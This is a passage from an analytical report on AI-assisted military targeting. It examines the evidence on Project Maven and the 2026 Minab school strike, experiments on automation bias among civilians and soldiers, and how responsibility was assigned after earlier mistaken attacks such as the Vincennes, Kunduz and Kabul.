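Most of the rise came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher toll per strike accounts for about 19.

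The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about nine of 64 (one in seven) to about 31 of 153 (one in five), but this may be due to chance. If the risk of civilian harm had stayed the same, a gap at least that wide would still appear roughly a quarter of the time. The increase in the number of strikes is far too large to be chance, but there is a strong explanation for it other than Maven.

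In March 2017, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before that, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that they would not harm civilians. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower down the chain of command approve strikes. Bot Mutiny notes that The Intercept's article acknowledges these changes, along with the military's growing use of private contractors. Looser rules would likely produce more strikes and more civilian deaths per strike, with or without Maven. They had been in force for about eight months of the "before" period, which makes it harder still to separate their effect from the software's.

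Both independent and official counts are uncertain. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that Airwars' broad criteria, which help to catch covert American strikes, risk attributing other countries' strikes to the United States. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command admitted to only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of operations in Somalia, although it had internally tracked seven reports of attacks alleged to have killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in the first half of 2019 alone.

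According to Manson, Maven's first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10%. Somalia was not new terrain for the models, because developers had first trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from there, so these figures are not good evidence that the software contributed to the deaths. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, described Somalia to Manson as "more of a free-for-all" than the wars that drew more attention. His comment suggests a relaxed attitude to trying out the software there, but it does not connect the software with any particular death.

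Shabibi's more modest conclusion, that there is no evidence of Maven reducing harm, is sound, but the same figures could not have revealed a benefit. If Maven had prevented some deaths while the looser rules caused many more, the table would look much the same. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to know which of the 153 strikes used Maven and compare them with similar strikes that did not. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it, and according to The Intercept, it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across enough cases.

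### The school in Minab, Iran

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) puts the death toll at at least 157, including 120 schoolchildren and at least 26 staff. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed.

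The Pentagon's internal report on the strike was still unpublished in late October. The fullest account of its contents comes from a Bloomberg investigation in September that cited officials involved in the review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, summarises that investigation. The headline overstates AI's role, because the officials described several failures and only one involved AI.

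The earliest failure came years before the strike. The school stood on land once inside a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Amnesty International's finding that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. A 2018 satellite image showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, but US databases still listed the site as military. One analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. The Decoder, relaying a Los Angeles Times report, also names the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures.

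Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian harm staff by about 90%. CENTCOM's team went from ten people to one, and no civilian harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month. Maven had cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Bloomberg reported that some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and that it did not do so for Minab.

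CNN's sources put more of the blame on commanders. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was badly out of date. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* places those warnings inside the Pentagon's target-development platform.

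The two accounts may concern different kinds of warning, which could explain why staff were waiting for Maven to raise an alert if alerts already existed. Commanders seem to have ignored alerts that nobody had verified a record recently. Such alerts could apply to a great many old records, so commanders in a hurry could dismiss them as routine. Bloomberg's sources seem to have been hoping for a warning based on a comparison of the record with newer images, which might have revealed a playground.

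### Did software contribute to the Minab strike?

Sources disagree about how much Maven did. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Decoder adds that Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, was part of the system and that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

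Semafor's sources blamed people, not AI. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. General David Petraeus, who had defended the identification in Takhar, said in October 2026 that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision. He is probably right, but that does not show what the software contributed. A human also made the final decision in every other case described so far.

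According to the published evidence, the mistake started in a database. Nobody has reported that an algorithm classified a current image of the school as a naval base. If Maven recommended the site because the database listed it as military, the recommendation only repeated the old error, but an operator could easily have mistaken it for independent confirmation.

Software still seems to have contributed, if Bloomberg's sources are right. It allowed a very fast pace, which left people less time to find the error, and some of them relied on it for a check it did not perform. They trusted it differently from the Israeli reviewers who approved Lavender's names. The CENTCOM staff may have taken the lack of a warning to mean that somebody, or something, had checked.

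The pace was also a choice. Spending five minutes on a recent satellite image of each of the first 1,000 targets would have taken about 83 hours, or one shift for ten or eleven analysts. Some targets would have needed much longer, but an analyst could have seen a playground within minutes. Lawfare argues that the real problem was the Defense Department's deeply flawed process for selecting targets, whether or not AI was part of it. Opinio Juris objects to asking whether an AI mistook the school for a military target, because that question treats the software as a separate source of error and ignores the wider system. Both arguments fit the reported facts better than the claim that AI chose the school or the claim that it played no part.

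### Who has answered for Minab

A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school, but President Trump at first suggested that Iran was responsible. A general from outside CENTCOM investigated and submitted a report in April, according to members of Congress, but CENTCOM held on to it. By early July, commanders had also not ordered the Defense Intelligence Agency's usual in-depth review of the intelligence. Cohen's sources said that CENTCOM had "locked down" what the service members told investigators, although those accounts might have helped commanders who were still launching strikes avoid the same mistake.

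A US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace the in-depth review, and that the report needed more work because the failures went back years and involved many layers. Other sources said that leaders wanted to avoid another embarrassment. A year earlier, the same agency's review of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites had contradicted Trump's claims of success, and the agency's director later lost his job. Both explanations could be partly true, but neither justifies withholding from Congress the unclassified summary that about two dozen Democratic senators had demanded.

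In October, Hegseth's advisers told staff that the report would not be released until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. By then, the Pentagon had not publicly named anyone as responsible or announced any punishment. A UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

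The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* reported in September that CENTCOM had tightened its targeting rules and was using more AI to verify intelligence. Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. This function might have caught the error in Minab, but it also gives staff more reason to assume that the software will catch the next one, so they need to know how often it fails.

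### The records an investigator would need

An investigator would need at least five records to work out what software contributed to a strike. The first two are the version of the software and its inputs, which are the images, reports and database entries it used. With these, the investigator could run the software again and see whether it made the same mistake. The third is the score or recommendation the operator saw on the screen, which has to be saved at the time because a language model may give a different answer when asked again. The fourth is the time spent on the target, which shows whether a real review was possible. The fifth is the name of each person who approved the target, which shows whom to interview.

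Very little of this is public for any of the Maven cases:

| Record | Al-Rawi, 2024 | Barisha, 2019 | Somalia, 2017–2019 | Minab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Missing | Imagery, not released | Missing | Partly known: an outdated database entry |
| Software version | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Score or recommendation shown | Missing | A vehicle detection; no score released | Missing | Maven reportedly recommended the site; the display is not public |
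| Time spent | Missing | Missing | Missing | "Minutes" for target lists in general, not for this site |
| Who approved | Missing | The ground commander, unnamed | Missing | Senior commanders, unnamed |

The reasons for the gaps differ. In Minab, investigators have interviewed the people involved and written a report, so the Pentagon probably has much of the information and is withholding it. For Somalia, the public lacks even a record of whether a given strike used Maven.

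The al-Rawi case is more worrying if CENTCOM's second statement is true, because then the military itself cannot trace a strike to the software that may have suggested it. Airwars reports that the NGA now puts a standard disclosure on AI-generated intelligence products, which may be a partial remedy. The disclosure would help an investigator only if it stayed with the target through to the strike file and the people who assess civilian harm looked for it.

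The missing version numbers become harder to replace as time passes. Palantir has changed Maven since February, so a test of the current software would not show what the operators saw before the missiles hit the school.

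## Experiments on whether people defer to a machine's advice to shoot

Researchers can set up imaginary decisions to shoot, in which they know the right answer and control the machine's advice. They cannot rerun the real reviews that came before the Minab strike or the bombings in Gaza. In some of these experiments, people deferred to the machine much too easily. In others, they showed *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is right or more reliable than one's own judgment.

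### A robot that guessed

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, put 558 people in charge of simulated drone strikes: 135 students in a laboratory and 423 Americans online. The researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage after a drone strike, so that they would take the task seriously.

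Each participant's drone visited 12 places. At each one, the participant saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with one symbol for enemies or another for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had. A robot gave its opinion, the participant answered again, and then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as able to process such images but fallible. In fact it did not process the images, and it randomly disagreed with the participant half the time.

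| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

UC Merced's press release, *Study* (2024), rounds this to a fall from about 70% to about 50%. Those figures cover only the trials where the robot disagreed. People almost always kept their answers when the robot agreed, so their accuracy over all 12 trials would have fallen only about half as far, to roughly 63% in the laboratory and 53% online.

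Participants would have done better to ignore the robot. Their first answers were right about 70% of the time, and the robot disagreed without regard to whether those answers were right, so about 70% of its objections were wrong. But participants had no good way of knowing this. The symbol was no longer visible, nobody told them how they were doing, and those who changed their answers had rated their confidence in their first answers at only about 50 out of 100.

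In only 12 trials, participants could hardly have distinguished the robot from a partner as good as themselves, although Holbrook and colleagues suggest that they might have realised it was faulty because it disagreed so often. Two observers who are each right 70% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, will disagree in 42% of trials, or about five in 12, and the robot disagreed in six.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that unsure people will defer to a machine that seems built for the task, even when they believe lives are at stake. It is weaker evidence that people defer more to machines than to other people, because it included no human adviser for comparison. Making the robot look human had little effect. Online, people changed their answers 67.9% of the time for a humanoid robot that talked and 65.1% for a box that displayed text. They deferred more if they thought the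 robot was intelligent.

Participants were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian", which is mildly reassuring. That reluctance doesn't offer the same protection when someone reviews a target list, because the software has already called everyone on the list an enemy and the reviewer may never have thought otherwise.

### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

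A larger experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024), did include human advisers. It tested about 9,000 adults in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had ten or seven seconds to answer.

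After each first answer, most participants received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers described each adviser as either extensively tested or still in training. Participants could then change their answer, and did so in 23% of the rounds with advice.

Participants changed their answers most often for the human when the adviser was extensively tested, but more often for the algorithm when the adviser was still in training. Those who had done badly during practice were also more likely to change their answers.

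The main finding is that people's response to an algorithm's advice varied with how much they already knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined quiz answers, familiarity with the subject and experience of using or programming such systems into one score. Their statistical model predicts that people with the lowest scores would change their answers 20% of the time after an algorithm's advice, compared with 25% for people with somewhat higher scores and 16% for those with the highest. The researchers compare this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. On this view, complete beginners distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and experts know when to question it.

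The numbers only partly support that. Changing an answer counted the same whether the advice was right or wrong, so a rate of 25% does not necessarily show more bias than a rate of 16%. The 16% is also the curve's prediction for experts, and there were very few of them. The average score was 0.23 out of a maximum of 1, and only 25 people got both quiz questions completely right.

An additional analysis gives better support. Among people who had done badly in practice, the researchers looked at changes that either corrected a mistake or introduced one. The share that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as knowledge of AI increased. People who know more about AI therefore seem to use its advice better, although people who choose to learn about AI may differ in other ways.

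### West Point cadets

The aircraft task needs no military training, but soldiers might approach it differently. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave it to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Their analysis of mistakes covered only advice from the algorithm in the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to work out the right answer.

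| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all those trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, in a model of wrong-advice trials only | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to right advice, as a share of all those trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second and third rows differ because they cover different trials. Cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), but the advice was right in about half of the 516. Excluding the right-advice trials roughly doubles the cadets' rate, to 20 in about 258 (7.8%), and raises the civilians' rate from 9.0% to about 18%. The published figures of 8.3% and 18.2% come from a statistical model that also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI, but most of the increase comes from excluding those trials.

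Even the higher figures understate how persuasive wrong advice was. It could mislead only people whose first answer was right, because it agreed with those who were already wrong. If first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds (77% for cadets and 52% for civilians), wrong advice contradicted about 199 right answers from cadets, who gave up about 10% of them, and about 414 from civilians, who gave up about 35%. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit, but they suggest that the cadets were much harder to mislead.

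The last row has a similar problem. Kahn and colleagues call not switching to right advice "algorithm aversion" and conclude that the two groups were equally prone to it. But the counts appear to include people who were already right and had no reason to switch. About 258 of the cadets' trials would have had right advice, and 229 of them count as aversion. Cadets who identified 77% of practice aircraft correctly seem unlikely to have rejected good advice nearly nine times in ten, so most of them probably agreed with it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the software from confidence in a first answer. The real rate of aversion could be much lower than 44%, and it could differ between the two groups. The rate matters because rejecting correct information can also get people killed. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected what its system showed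 before shooting down an Iranian airliner.

Kahn and colleagues think that West Point's teaching on AI and decision-making may explain the cadets' advantage, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI and were more sceptical of the idea that it is more accurate than people. Yet in the statistical model of trials where the advice was wrong, neither knowledge of AI nor attitudes to it predicted who would follow it. West Point also selects its students, and the civilians came from nine countries and had answered three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI tools. Comparing cadets before and after a particular course would give better evidence that training works.

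### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

A newer study, *Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, July 2026), is closer to real targeting because it used a replica of an AI system that recommends military targets. Its two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

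*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes what is evidently the same work, done with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than the software, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Giving them more detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, and objects that legal scholars often assume this bias without testing for it. He also stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

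The result challenges the idea that soldiers automatically obey a computer. But it compares trust in software with trust in people, not with how much trust either deserves. If soldiers approved 80% of strikes recommended by officers and 70% of the same strikes recommended by software, that would count as aversion to software, even if only half of the strikes were justified.

The effect of the extra detail is also hard to judge. According to the abstract, explanations led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the software's recommendations. The explanations also made people more willing to approve the recommendations, which helps only if the recommendations are good. A detailed and accurate explanation can still point to the wrong person, such as the courier's mechanic in the invented town.

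Citing the paper's tables, a reader commented on the blog post that participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If so, a study of students identifying symbols or aircraft will miss an important influence on soldiers in a war.

Smaller studies also found that people resisted advice. The Australian Army Research Centre describes experiments in which AI made no detectable difference to decisions, apparently because participants trusted what they could see. The National Intelligence University (2023), which trains American intelligence staff, reported that self-rated experts engaged only reluctantly with more sophisticated algorithms. Self-described non-experts accepted recommendations more readily when the presentation changed each time, though the recommendations concerned software settings, not targets.

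### Why the results differ

The experiments' headline results conflict less than they appear to, because they measure different things. Holbrook and colleagues counted how often people backed down after being contradicted. The West Point study's 9.0% figure for civilians is a share of all trials, including the many in which nobody contradicted them.

| | Simulated drone strikes | Nine-country survey | West Point comparison |
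|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the advice | Random | Right or wrong at random | Right or wrong at random |
| Could participants work out the answer? | Only from memory | In the easier rounds | Yes, in the rounds analysed |
| Time to give a first answer | Unlimited, after a brief look | 10 or 7 seconds | 10 or 7 seconds |
| What the main figure counts | Changes after a contradiction | Any change of answer | Changes to a wrong answer |

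By the rough estimate above, civilians in the aircraft task gave up a right answer about 35% of the time when wrong advice contradicted it. That is still well below the 67% of answers that people changed in the online drone experiment, but much closer than 9%. Most of the remaining gap is probably because the advice was easier to check in the aircraft task. People who had seen the shape of a wing could compare it with a guide, while people in the drone experiment who had forgotten a symbol could only guess or trust the robot. The Australian result also fits this explanation.

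Time limits do not explain the gap, since the participants with unlimited time to answer deferred the most. Extra time helps only if people can still examine what they are judging, and these participants could not look again at a symbol they had seen for less than a second.

In all three experiments the machine's advice was no better than a coin toss, so participants had little to gain by following it. Real systems are presumably better, which can make their mistakes harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. Similarly, the Israeli officer B. said that reviewers dropped their extra checks after finding Lavender right most of the time.

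### What makes people defer, and what helps

Research outside the military points to similar causes. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies, about a third of them in healthcare. People relied on wrong advice more when they were short of time, overloaded or inexperienced, when they trusted the system, and when its output was hard to verify.

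Expertise reduced people's deference to wrong advice but did not eliminate it. In one study, 27 radiologists read breast scans with an AI's suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced group fell from about 80% to 20%, and that of the most experienced from 82% to 46%. Other studies found that people mainly followed advice that matched what they already believed. In one, participants were more likely to act on an algorithm's low score for a teacher if the teacher's name sounded Moroccan. Analysts who already suspect a journalist of belonging to al-Qaeda may accept a high score for the same reason, even if they don't especially trust computers.

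Several remedies have some evidence behind them:

| Measure | What the studies in the review found |
|---|---|
| Teaching people about the subject itself | Non-experts relied less on wrong predictions |
| Warning them that the AI makes mistakes | They checked its recommendations more |
| Stressing that they are responsible | No significant effect on how much they checked |
| Explaining the AI's reasoning | Often raised trust without improving accuracy |
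| Making them decide before they see the advice | Less reliance on wrong advice, though some people then clung to their first answer |
| Giving them more time | Weakened the pull of the AI's suggestion |

The third row comes from a study of hiring, so it may not apply to soldiers. If it does, telling operators they are responsible could determine who gets blamed without making them more careful. Users also tend to dislike designs that help them reject bad advice. In one experiment, people preferred designs that demanded less thought, even though these left them more likely to follow bad advice.

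Romeo and Conti conclude that designers should get people to verify advice independently. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, recommend changing design and working processes as well as training. This is sensible, because a trained operator who has no means of checking the machine's answer must still rely on it.

The drone and aircraft experiments may underestimate deference in targeting, because their participants answered before the machine did, and the evidence suggests that deciding first makes people defer less. Someone reviewing a list like Lavender's sees a name only because the software has flagged it, and has no earlier judgment to defend.

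### What the experiments leave out

None of these experiments reproduces the main difficulty with metadata, which is that the operator can't see whether someone is a militant. Participants had at least glimpsed the symbol, and an aircraft has visible features, such as its wings.

The participants were also free to say no. Unlike the officers who described using Lavender, they were not pressed for more targets or ordered to accept the machine's output, and no superior had already endorsed the advice. Those in the drone and aircraft experiments made only 10 or 12 decisions each. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that Lavender's reviewers had only seconds per name were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected confidence levels that commanders had accepted. Either way, the reviewer worked under a policy that somebody else had set. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures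 tell staff to trust an algorithm too much, the fault lies with the organisation, not with an operator's bias. They suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory.

War on the Rocks (2026) makes a similar argument about institutions that value speed and apparent certainty over deliberation. In ordinary automation bias, a commander can see several options and gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends. If a fast workflow has already removed the other options, the commander may not realise there was a choice.

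The drone and aircraft experiments also did not test whether people fail to act because a machine gives no warning. Psychologists call this an *error of omission*, as opposed to an *error of commission*, which is acting on wrong advice. The CENTCOM staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence would have made an error of omission. An experiment could test for it by letting participants correct a target record after the software gave no warning.

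### Why checking the same data again removes few errors

A review by an operator with unlimited time, no quota and no bias could still fail if it used only the data the software had already used. An example with invented numbers shows why.

Software flags 1,000 people, of whom 800 are fighters and 200 are civilians. Twenty of the civilians are on the list because of processing faults, such as calls attached to the wrong number. The other 180 have accurate but misleading phone records, like the mechanic who called a courier and the nurse who worked nights.

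The first reviewer has only the phone records but never misreads them, and so finds all 20 faults. The other 180 civilians stay on the list because they did make the calls that led the software to flag them.

The second reviewer ignores the phone records and asks neighbours what each person does for a living. The neighbours are not very reliable, and based on their answers the reviewer clears 70% of the civilians but also 10% of the fighters.

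| | Civilians left on the list | Fighters left on the list | Share of the list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Perfect check of the same phone records | 180 | 800 | 18% |
| Imperfect check with neighbours | 60 | 720 | 8% |

Asking the neighbours, a mediocre source, removes 140 errors, while the perfect reading removes 20, because the neighbours' mistakes have different causes from the software's. The result depends on how many errors are processing faults. If half were, the perfect reading would remove 100 and leave 11% of the list wrong, which is much better but still worse than asking the neighbours.

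A second source is independent only if it could be right when the first is wrong. In Takhar, local election coverage would have met that standard, unlike another reading of the same SIM card.

In the illustration, independent checks let 80 fighters escape the list, and somebody has to find and question neighbours of 1,000 people without warning the targets. An army might manage that for a few dozen senior commanders, but it would struggle to do it for 37,000 names in the middle of a war.

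## Who was punished after four mistaken attacks

Critics of automated targeting fear that when a strike kills the wrong people, a junior operator will take the blame for the machine and for the commanders who chose to use it. The attacks in Takhar and Minab don't show whether this happens, because the military denies making a mistake in the first and has not publicly named anyone responsible for the second. Four other attacks provide evidence on this, because official investigators published at least their main findings. American forces shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and a British jet in 2003, destroyed a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, and killed members of one family in Kabul in 2021. None involved scoring people by metadata, so they are evidence of how armed forces assign blame, not of how well such software works.

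### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human nearest the controls of an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures, which protects the technology's reputation. She took the name from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash, though a car's crumple zone protects the people inside rather than the technology. The idea applies only when the human had little real control and still takes most of the blame.

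Two of the accidents she drew on were the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean the valve was shut. On Flight 447, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving pilots who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude to fly the plane. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. In both cases, much of the public blame went to the people at the controls.

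A 2018 crash in Arizona fits the idea more closely. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Vasquez was partly to blame because she had been looking at a phone, but Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving.

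### The Vincennes: correct data and wrong reports

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. Seven minutes later the ship's missiles hit the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the plane accurately. Its recordings show the plane climbing steadily inside its assigned air corridor, according to the official inquiry, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988).

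The crew thought the airliner was an F-14 fighter diving towards them. Early on, an operator picked up a brief identification signal of a kind that Iranian F-14s used. He had left his instrument set to listen at the airport's distance for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, so the signal may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground. Another operator then kept announcing that the plane was descending, although his console would have shown it climbing. The inquiry attributed this to combat stress, and also suggested that he might have confused the plane's altitude with its range, which was falling.

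The senior air-defence officer did not check his own console before passing these reports to the captain, Will Rogers. He testified that the data "doesn't mean anything" because he had reacted to people he thought reliable. Another officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement. Rogers had less than four minutes between first hearing of the threat and deciding to fire. The rear admiral commanding the task force had agreed to the attack on condition that the ship warned the aircraft first. The ship did so several times, but the airliner's pilot was probably not listening on the frequency it used.

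The crew trusted one another over the system's correct data, which was close to the opposite of automation bias. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on that data.

Fogarty nevertheless found no negligence and recommended no discipline. General George Crist, who headed CENTCOM, agreed that Rogers had made the correct decision on the facts available to him, but censured the air-defence officer by letter for not checking the information he passed on. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, advised against the letter and argued that Iran was mainly responsible because it had let an airliner fly into a battle. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci withdrew the censure. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* identified the officer as a Lieutenant Commander Lustig, which puts him in the middle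 ranks.

The inquiry called Aegis's performance excellent, but Fogarty recommended changes to the system. The large screens in front of the captain could not display altitude, and the identification instrument did not automatically follow the aircraft its operator had selected. Better displays might have exposed both of the crew's main errors. The inquiry did not examine who had approved the existing displays.

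### The Tornado: a wrong classification and a crew trained to trust it

In the second case, the computer misidentified the target. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq, killing its pilot and navigator. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the symbol on the crew's screen showed it coming straight at them.

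An RAF Board of Inquiry examined the case in parallel with the US Army, and the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Board's findings. The computer's criteria were very broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The Board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The jet also failed to answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because of a power failure its crew didn't know about. All coalition aircraft used a simpler set of codes that might have identified the jet, but the battery had not loaded them.

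The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not focused on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The Patriot's crew launched the missile. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the Patriot was operating "in autonomous mode", which could suggest that it fired by itself. In the Ministry's summary, "autonomous" means that the battery was working without a direct link to its headquarters, because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The crew also lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown the jet was friendly.

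The Board named eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot's criteria, rules, training or equipment. CENTCOM's investigators found that the crew had followed the rules and not been negligent. Nobody faced charges or discipline, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### Kunduz: a hospital on the no-strike list

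On 3 October 2015, an AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, for half an hour. The hospital was run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). The US military had listed it as a protected site for a year, and at least 35 people had received its coordinates by email in the days before the attack. The gunship took off 69 minutes early without the list of protected sites. Headquarters emailed the list to the aircraft, but a communications system failed and the message did not arrive in time.

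American special forces in the city wanted the gunship to support an Afghan raid on a different compound. *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres*, by Major General William Hickman (released in 2016), found that the aircraft had moved away to avoid a threat from the ground, which made its sensors less precise, and that the coordinates for the raid led the crew to an empty field. They picked out a large compound about 300 metres away, which was the hospital. The air controller on the ground confirmed that it was the target, although neither he nor his commander could see it.

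The crew then had a good chance to correct the mistake. After the aircraft moved back over the city, somebody re-entered the coordinates, and this time they led to the right compound. The crew asked for a description and was told to expect an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate. The hospital also broadly matched that description, so the crew went back to it. As on the Vincennes, people set aside their equipment's correct reading because of what somebody told them.

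The ground force commander said he had acted to protect the Afghan convoy, which he believed was under fire. Hickman found this implausible, because the convoy was about nine kilometres from its objective and nobody was attacking it. The report concludes that the ground force commander "willfully violated" the rules of engagement by ordering an offensive strike, and that the aircraft's commander should not have carried it out after watching the site for 68 minutes without seeing any hostile act. The released version withholds both officers' names.

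Hickman also blamed "leadership failures at many levels". Headquarters staff had not kept track of the operation, and the order to stop firing did not reach the aircraft until 19 minutes after MSF telephoned to say its hospital was under attack. One of the report's recommendations, which applies well beyond Kunduz, is that each headquarters accept the risk that goes with its power to approve operations, instead of "retaining the authority and delegating the risk to subordinate units".

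The investigation counted 30 deaths, and MSF later raised the figure to 42. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon disciplines 16 for deadly attack on Doctors Without Borders hospital* (2016) reports that commanders suspended one officer from command and ordered him out of Afghanistan, issued letters of reprimand to seven people, sent six for counselling and ordered two to retrain. The Intercept's *Pentagon Denies War Crimes Allegations in Kunduz Hospital Killings* (2016) reports that the 16 people disciplined included a two-star general, the aircrew and members of the special forces.

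### Kabul: following the wrong car

The last case was a drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan. It killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine others, seven of them children. The military had intelligence that Islamic State's Afghan branch was using a white Toyota Corolla. According to Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*, a strike cell in Qatar mistook Ahmadi for a threat and followed his car, also a white Corolla, around the city.

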